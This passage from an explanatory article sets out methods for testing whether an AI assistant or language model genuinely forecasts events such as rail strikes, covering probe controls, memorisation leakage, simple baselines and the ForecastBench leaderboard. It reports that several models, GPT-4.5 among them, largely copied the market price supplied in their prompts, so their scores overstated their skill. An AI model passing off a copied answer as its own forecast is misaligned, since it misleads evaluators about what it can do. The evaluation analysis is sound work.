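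The reported score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes scored 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for the other. The probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result. The real probe beat its control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though in one case it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

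The booking tester can do the same with detail by shuffling the strike outcomes among the 200 detailed messages and, separately, among the 200 brief ones. Since 80% of the strikes with detailed messages went ahead and 80% of those with brief messages did not, a probe that detects only how detailed a message is will still get about 80% right on the shuffled outcomes. If the probe also gets 80% on the real outcomes, the tester has no evidence that it detects anything else. A score of 88% on the real outcomes would suggest that the activations contain other information about the strikes. Shuffling all 400 outcomes together would have the same weakness as the coin flip, because detail would no longer predict the outcomes.

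The matched control covers only the shortcut the tester thought of, so the extra 8 points could come from some other cue in the messages. Strikes from the same dispute also need to be all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise, the probe may identify the dispute and reuse its outcome from the training set.

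## Unresolved events, comparison models and simple baselines

Matched controls test one suspected cue at a time, on items the tester has invented or altered. Testers can also measure skill on real events by recording the bookings before anyone knows whether a strike will go ahead, comparing the assistant with a model that could not have known the outcomes, or giving credit only for accuracy beyond what a simple rule achieves.

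### Answers recorded before the outcome exists

A tester who uses past strikes already has the outcomes, but the assistant may have them too, from memory or a web search. The tester can instead have the assistant book for strikes that are still under negotiation and score the bookings later. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecast as admissible only if it depends solely on information available at the time. An outcome that doesn't exist yet can't leak into the forecast through a search (feature leakage, in the paper's terms) or the model's memory (parametric leakage).

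The outcome must be undecided when the assistant books, not just unannounced. If a union tells its members on Monday that a strike is off, but the official notice doesn't come out until Wednesday, an assistant that books on Tuesday can look up the answer. The tester should therefore set the booking deadline well before the talks are due to end.

Base rates can still help an assistant predict unresolved events. If it knows which unions usually go through with their strikes, it can use that knowledge on future strikes as well as past ones. Some wording habits can help it too. A tester who doesn't know the outcome can't reveal it in the message, but may still write more about disputes that look serious. If serious disputes more often end in strikes, an assistant that predicts a strike when the message is more detailed is relying on the tester's own forecast. It could also rely on a forecast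 from a newspaper or a betting market.

The strikes should also have fixed dates, because scoring only the cases that settle early would distort the result, as it does in backtests.

Live tests are slow, which tends to keep them small. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. They also chose a team of ten bots to compare with the professionals, using the bots' results on the other questions so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99.

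The bot team averaged −1.25 on a scale where zero is a tie, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. With only 99 questions, the result is consistent with a modest lead for either side. The professionals' forecasts were hidden, but a bot could still have found forecasts made by other people.

### Deciding beforehand what an action means

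In an indirect test, the tester also has to decide before the first booking which action counts as which prediction. A coach ticket counts as predicting a strike, and a train ticket as predicting none. But an assistant can also book both, book neither, or change the booking the next day. If the tester counts a success whenever the traveller holds a valid ticket, an assistant that always buys both will score 100% without predicting anything. A better rule is to score only the tickets held at a fixed hour and give half a point for holding both or neither, which keeps that assistant's expected score at 50%.

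If a tester chooses which action counts as a prediction after seeing the outcomes, a chance match can look like a prediction. Suppose the logs record 20 other things the assistant sometimes does, such as checking the weather or reserving a hotel, all unrelated to strikes. If these actions are independent, the chance that at least one fits the outcomes at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tester who finds that hotel reservations "predicted" the strikes therefore has only a hypothesis to test on the next set of strikes.

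The tester can use practice requests to check whether the chosen rule makes sense, telling the assistant outright that a strike is confirmed or that the union has called it off, then checking that it books accordingly. If it books the train when told the strike is confirmed, its tickets don't show what it expects. The rule should also record how bad each of the two mistakes would be, since this affects what a ticket shows about the assistant's expectations.

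Finally, the tester can publish the rules and a hash of the booking log before the outcomes are known. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and editing the file later would change the code.

### Why scores on past events cannot separate memory from skill

Testers still like to use past events because they can score hundreds of them in a day. To check for memory, they usually compare a model's scores on events from before its training data ended with its scores on later events, and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. In August 2026, Zhang and Stadie showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can fail badly.

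One study scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised an outcome. It split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's lead over the human crowd in each. Four of the five did significantly better against the crowd on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. The usual check would have flagged all four for memorisation.

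The likely reason is that a model's information goes out of date after its training data ends, so its forecasts get worse for later events even without leakage. A score on past events therefore mixes skill, recent information and leakage.

Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Zhang and Stadie write

observed error = honest error − leakage.

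There is no leakage after the cutoff, so 0.20 is the model's true forecasting error. Before the cutoff, the tester sees only the true error minus the effect of leakage, which is 0.15. The true error there could also be 0.15, if recent knowledge explains the whole advantage, or 0.20, if leakage lowered it by 0.05. It could even be 1, the worst possible Brier score, if leakage lowered it by 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that every leakage value between 0 and 0.85 fits the same data. Scoring more events measures the 0.15 more precisely but doesn't narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the model's true error might have been higher on the older events.

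Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a model with no such memory would give a strike a 60% chance of going ahead, and it does, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a half-remembered report moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, which removes three-quarters of the error. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the error.

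The largest gains come on events the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted outcomes, 64 documents per question improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. A tester who suspects that a model has memorized outcomes should therefore check the most surprising strikes first.

### What a known cutoff or a clean model adds

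Zhang and Stadie show that, under certain assumptions, a tester can measure leakage with one suitable piece of outside information. A reliable cutoff date can work, because a model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually past that date, while its memory of outcomes stops abruptly there.

This method is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly on the same date. It measures leakage only for events close to the cutoff, and it may underestimate that leakage. The training data may contain few reports about the final weeks before the cutoff, and some outcomes from just after the cutoff may have been practically settled before it.

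Alternatively, the tester can use a comparison model that is clean, meaning that it has no memory of any of the outcomes. Suppose the comparison model scores 0.21 on the earlier events and 0.24 on the later ones. It gets worse by 0.03 through honest causes alone. The model under test gets worse by 0.05, so the estimated leakage is

(0.20 − 0.15) − (0.24 − 0.21) = 0.02,

and its corrected score on the earlier events is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The comparison model doesn't have to be equally accurate, because a constant difference between the two cancels out. But it has to benefit equally from recent knowledge.

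A weak comparison model often fails that condition. If it forecasts too poorly to use recent knowledge, its scores will hardly change, and the calculation will count the better model's recent knowledge as leakage. For example, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when they compared it with GPT-5, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

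The researchers had chosen GPT-5 before seeing these results, using a rule that compared the models' scores over time on leak-free questions. Even so, the result has a large gap, because the comparison split the questions at July 2025 and could not detect equal leakage on both sides. Qwen's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so it might have memorised outcomes from both periods.

A natural comparison for the booking assistant is an earlier version whose training ended before any of the strikes. It would receive the same messages and could use their details just as well. Comparing the two scores can therefore show how much memory adds, but it can't isolate the effects of wording, because they are present in both scores.

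### Untainted models that beat chance

A model with no knowledge of an outcome does not always score at chance. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found this in *Reading or Remembering?*, a November study of how language models read central-bank documents.

They gave models only a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%, for each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. For comparison, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one version per year, each trained only on text from before the end of that year. As with the probes, the score is the chance of ranking a strong quarter above a weak one, and guessing scores 0.5.

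| Model or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using the version from the year before each question's date | 0.48 |
| Rule based on earlier growth | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT trained on text up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| Seven modern models | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The 2011 version scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which could not have been in its training data. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to general associations with dates and periods that happen to match the outcomes. All seven modern models appear to have memorized past growth when compared with 0.5, even though the weakest scored 0.66, barely above the 0.64 of a model whose training data could not have included most of the answers. Six of the seven still clearly outscored the year-by-year ChronoGPT models on the same questions, which is much better evidence of memorization than a score above 0.5.

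A second set of questions asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. Another family of models scored 0.79 on 31 decisions, despite having no access to the answers. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the score, so they drew no conclusions from those questions.

They also tested whether memory improved a forecast. They had the models read the Federal Reserve's documents and fed the readings into a program that estimated current economic growth. With readings from models that might remember the outcomes, the program's error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with readings from the memory-free models. The test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% to 13% or more, so it couldn't show whether memory was helping.

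A system with no leak and no information about the particular case may still score well above or below 50% on real events, unlike on fair coin flips. The booking assistant's 68% should therefore be compared with a better baseline than random guessing.

### Crediting only what a simple rule cannot do

A cue-only baseline is a simple model that receives only the suspected cue. In the booking test, a baseline that always follows the detail of the message fits 80% of the strikes, so the assistant's 68% is not evidence of accuracy beyond the cue, though it also doesn't show that the assistant used the cue.

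A tester can distinguish a cue-follower from a forecaster with the same score by checking whether the booking helps predict if a strike will go ahead once the style of the message is known. Of the 200 detailed messages, 160 came before strikes that went ahead. The table shows how often strikes go ahead after a detailed message, depending on the ticket booked, assuming that the forecaster's mistakes are unrelated to the style.

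| | Assistant booked the coach | Assistant booked the train |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-follower | 80% | 80% |
| Forecaster who ignores detail | 89% | 65% |

A simple program that predicts each strike from the style alone has a Brier score of 0.160. Adding the cue-follower's booking doesn't change this, but adding the forecaster's booking improves it to 0.146, even though the forecaster is less accurate than the rule. The program's accuracy stays at 80% because the more likely outcome is the same either way, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would miss the improvement. As with cue-conflict items, the tester should choose the cue in advance, and fit the program on some disputes and score it on others.

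The same method works for a base rate or a market price. An assistant whose only information is which unions usually strike adds nothing to a table of unions' past records. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model system that was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the consensus was more accurate than using the consensus alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price didn't fully reflect.

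Removing part of a system can also provide a baseline. Xu and colleagues cite a study of several systems that used a language model to forecast series of numbers. Taking out the language model left their accuracy unchanged or improved it, so any skill they had didn't come from the language model.

### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

ForecastBench shows how much the choice of baseline can change what a score means. Every two weeks it releases 500 questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, made by applying templates to data series such as inflation rates, and half are market questions from forecasting sites. The research organisation Epoch AI says the test has no risk of training contamination because the outcomes are unknown when models answer.

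On the main leaderboard, though, the standard prompt for a market question includes the market's forecast, usually from ten days before the deadline. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models were copying this forecast. GPT-4.5 outperformed the other models, including newer ones, on market questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it was given, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

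The correlation alone would be weak evidence of copying, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will be close to the market on those. The exact matches are harder to explain without copying.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity with superforecasters in July 2026, based on several systems. The best came from Cassi AI, which also became the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data showed no clear difference.

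The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024 and that the statistical link to current questions becomes less reliable over time. It also said that more results could change the rankings, and that the overlapping confidence intervals supported parity better than a lead for AI. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. Earlier in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had also noted that its first group of superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common.

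Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the announcement eight days later. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from people who worked largely alone in July 2024 and updated their forecasts little, whereas its superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were really dataset questions.

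Its most important objection for a test of forecasting skill was that nobody had shown whether the leading systems forecast independently or reworked market prices. It cited a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

### The score for copying the price

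In August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a system would score by submitting the supplied price unchanged. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by comparing each market forecast with the market's own price on the day forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that this price had an average Brier score of 0.0769. The Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so copying it would earn

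(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3.

But the prompts contained an older price, which was slightly less accurate. Where both prices were known, the older one's Brier score was worse by 0.0076, so copying it would earn

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.93.

The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt, so readers can see how much the price contributes. The last column gives the Brier score corresponding to each index value.

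| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the supplied price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

These models scored 68.1, well above 50, but they would have scored higher by repeating the price in the prompt. Almost all of their apparent skill came from that price, and their changes to it lowered the score on average.

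Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the more recent price from the due date, which is harder to beat. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored 70.93 or lower.

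Cassi and the superforecasters beat the due-date price when tested individually, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had singled out both entrants before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard. Many of the forecasts that put it there were also used in the August test, so selection still lowers Cassi's p-value.

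The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, since it comes from only 57 resolved market questions. They were also given the market price, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Since both humans and machines started from the market price, a fair comparison should measure how much each improved on it.

A score above 72.3 rules out simple copying of either price, but not copying of a better source. Some ForecastBench questions come from Manifold, a play-money site, and a system might beat Manifold's price by finding a real-money market on the same event and copying its price. Dominus accepts that closeness to a price doesn't show how a system made its forecast, and outside entrants don't publish their prompts.

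Dominus also found that scores from different dates aren't comparable. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The questions in the pool had become harder for the market, which lowered the index for everyone. A report that gives only the index can therefore make an unchanged forecaster seem to get worse. The gap between the forecaster's Brier score and the market's doesn't have this problem.

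The institute had already disclosed most of this. It had reported that the price helped models, explained its adjustment for difficulty and published a separate leaderboard for models without the price. Its parity claim is also compatible with Dominus's result, because two forecasters can be equally accurate without either having a proven lead over the market.

### Results since August

The gap between human and bot forecasters has narrowed on new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's professionals beat the bot team by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. Both sides answered the same questions, so the result doesn't depend on human forecasts from 2024.

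Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. It also reports that the company FutureSearch bets real money on Kalshi, a prediction market, when its AI's forecast suggests the price is wrong. Its $100,000 portfolio had gained 6% since June. Someone who agrees with the price has no reason to expect a profit, so betting directly measures how much a forecaster improves on the price.

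A few months of profit from one portfolio could still be luck. The report also describes a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. That result is even harder to interpret, because among so many traders some will do extremely well by chance.

### Matching the claim to the test

A convincing result on one kind of event may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. It expresses less certainty about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on these questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse.

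Similarly, the booking assistant's ability to predict strikes by large rail unions doesn't show that it can predict strikes by airport staff, or whether a signal failure will close the line. A tester who wants to claim that it can forecast rail strikes should sample unresolved questions from many rail disputes, worded the way travellers will ask them.

| Claim | Designs that support it | What remains open |
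|---|---|---|
| There is no leak in the test software | Random-outcome controls drawn beforehand and stored with the strike outcomes, plus planted leaks that the assistant does use | Leaks too small for the number of draws to reveal, and leaks that affect only strikes |
| The assistant did not remember or look up the outcomes | Unresolved events. For past events, a known cutoff or clean comparison model to measure memory, and a fixed archive for searches | Copied forecasts. For past events, also whether the assumptions about the cutoff or comparison model hold |
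| A suspected cue does not explain the score | Cue-conflict items, rewritten messages, or information beyond a cue-only baseline | Cues that nobody has suspected |
| The bookings express predictions and not just preferences | A rule fixed in advance for reading each action, and several kinds of decision about the same strike | Whether the predictions come from evidence or an accidental cue |
| The assistant responds to evidence about a dispute | Messages in which the evidence changes and the suspected cues stay the same | Whether its responses make it more accurate on real strikes |
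| The assistant adds to what is publicly known | Unresolved events, scored against the base rate and any available market price | Whether it copied a better source |
| The assistant forecasts this kind of event | Unresolved strikes from many separate disputes, with a gain over the base rate, the market price and the suspected cues | Other kinds of event, and strikes after unions or employers change their habits |
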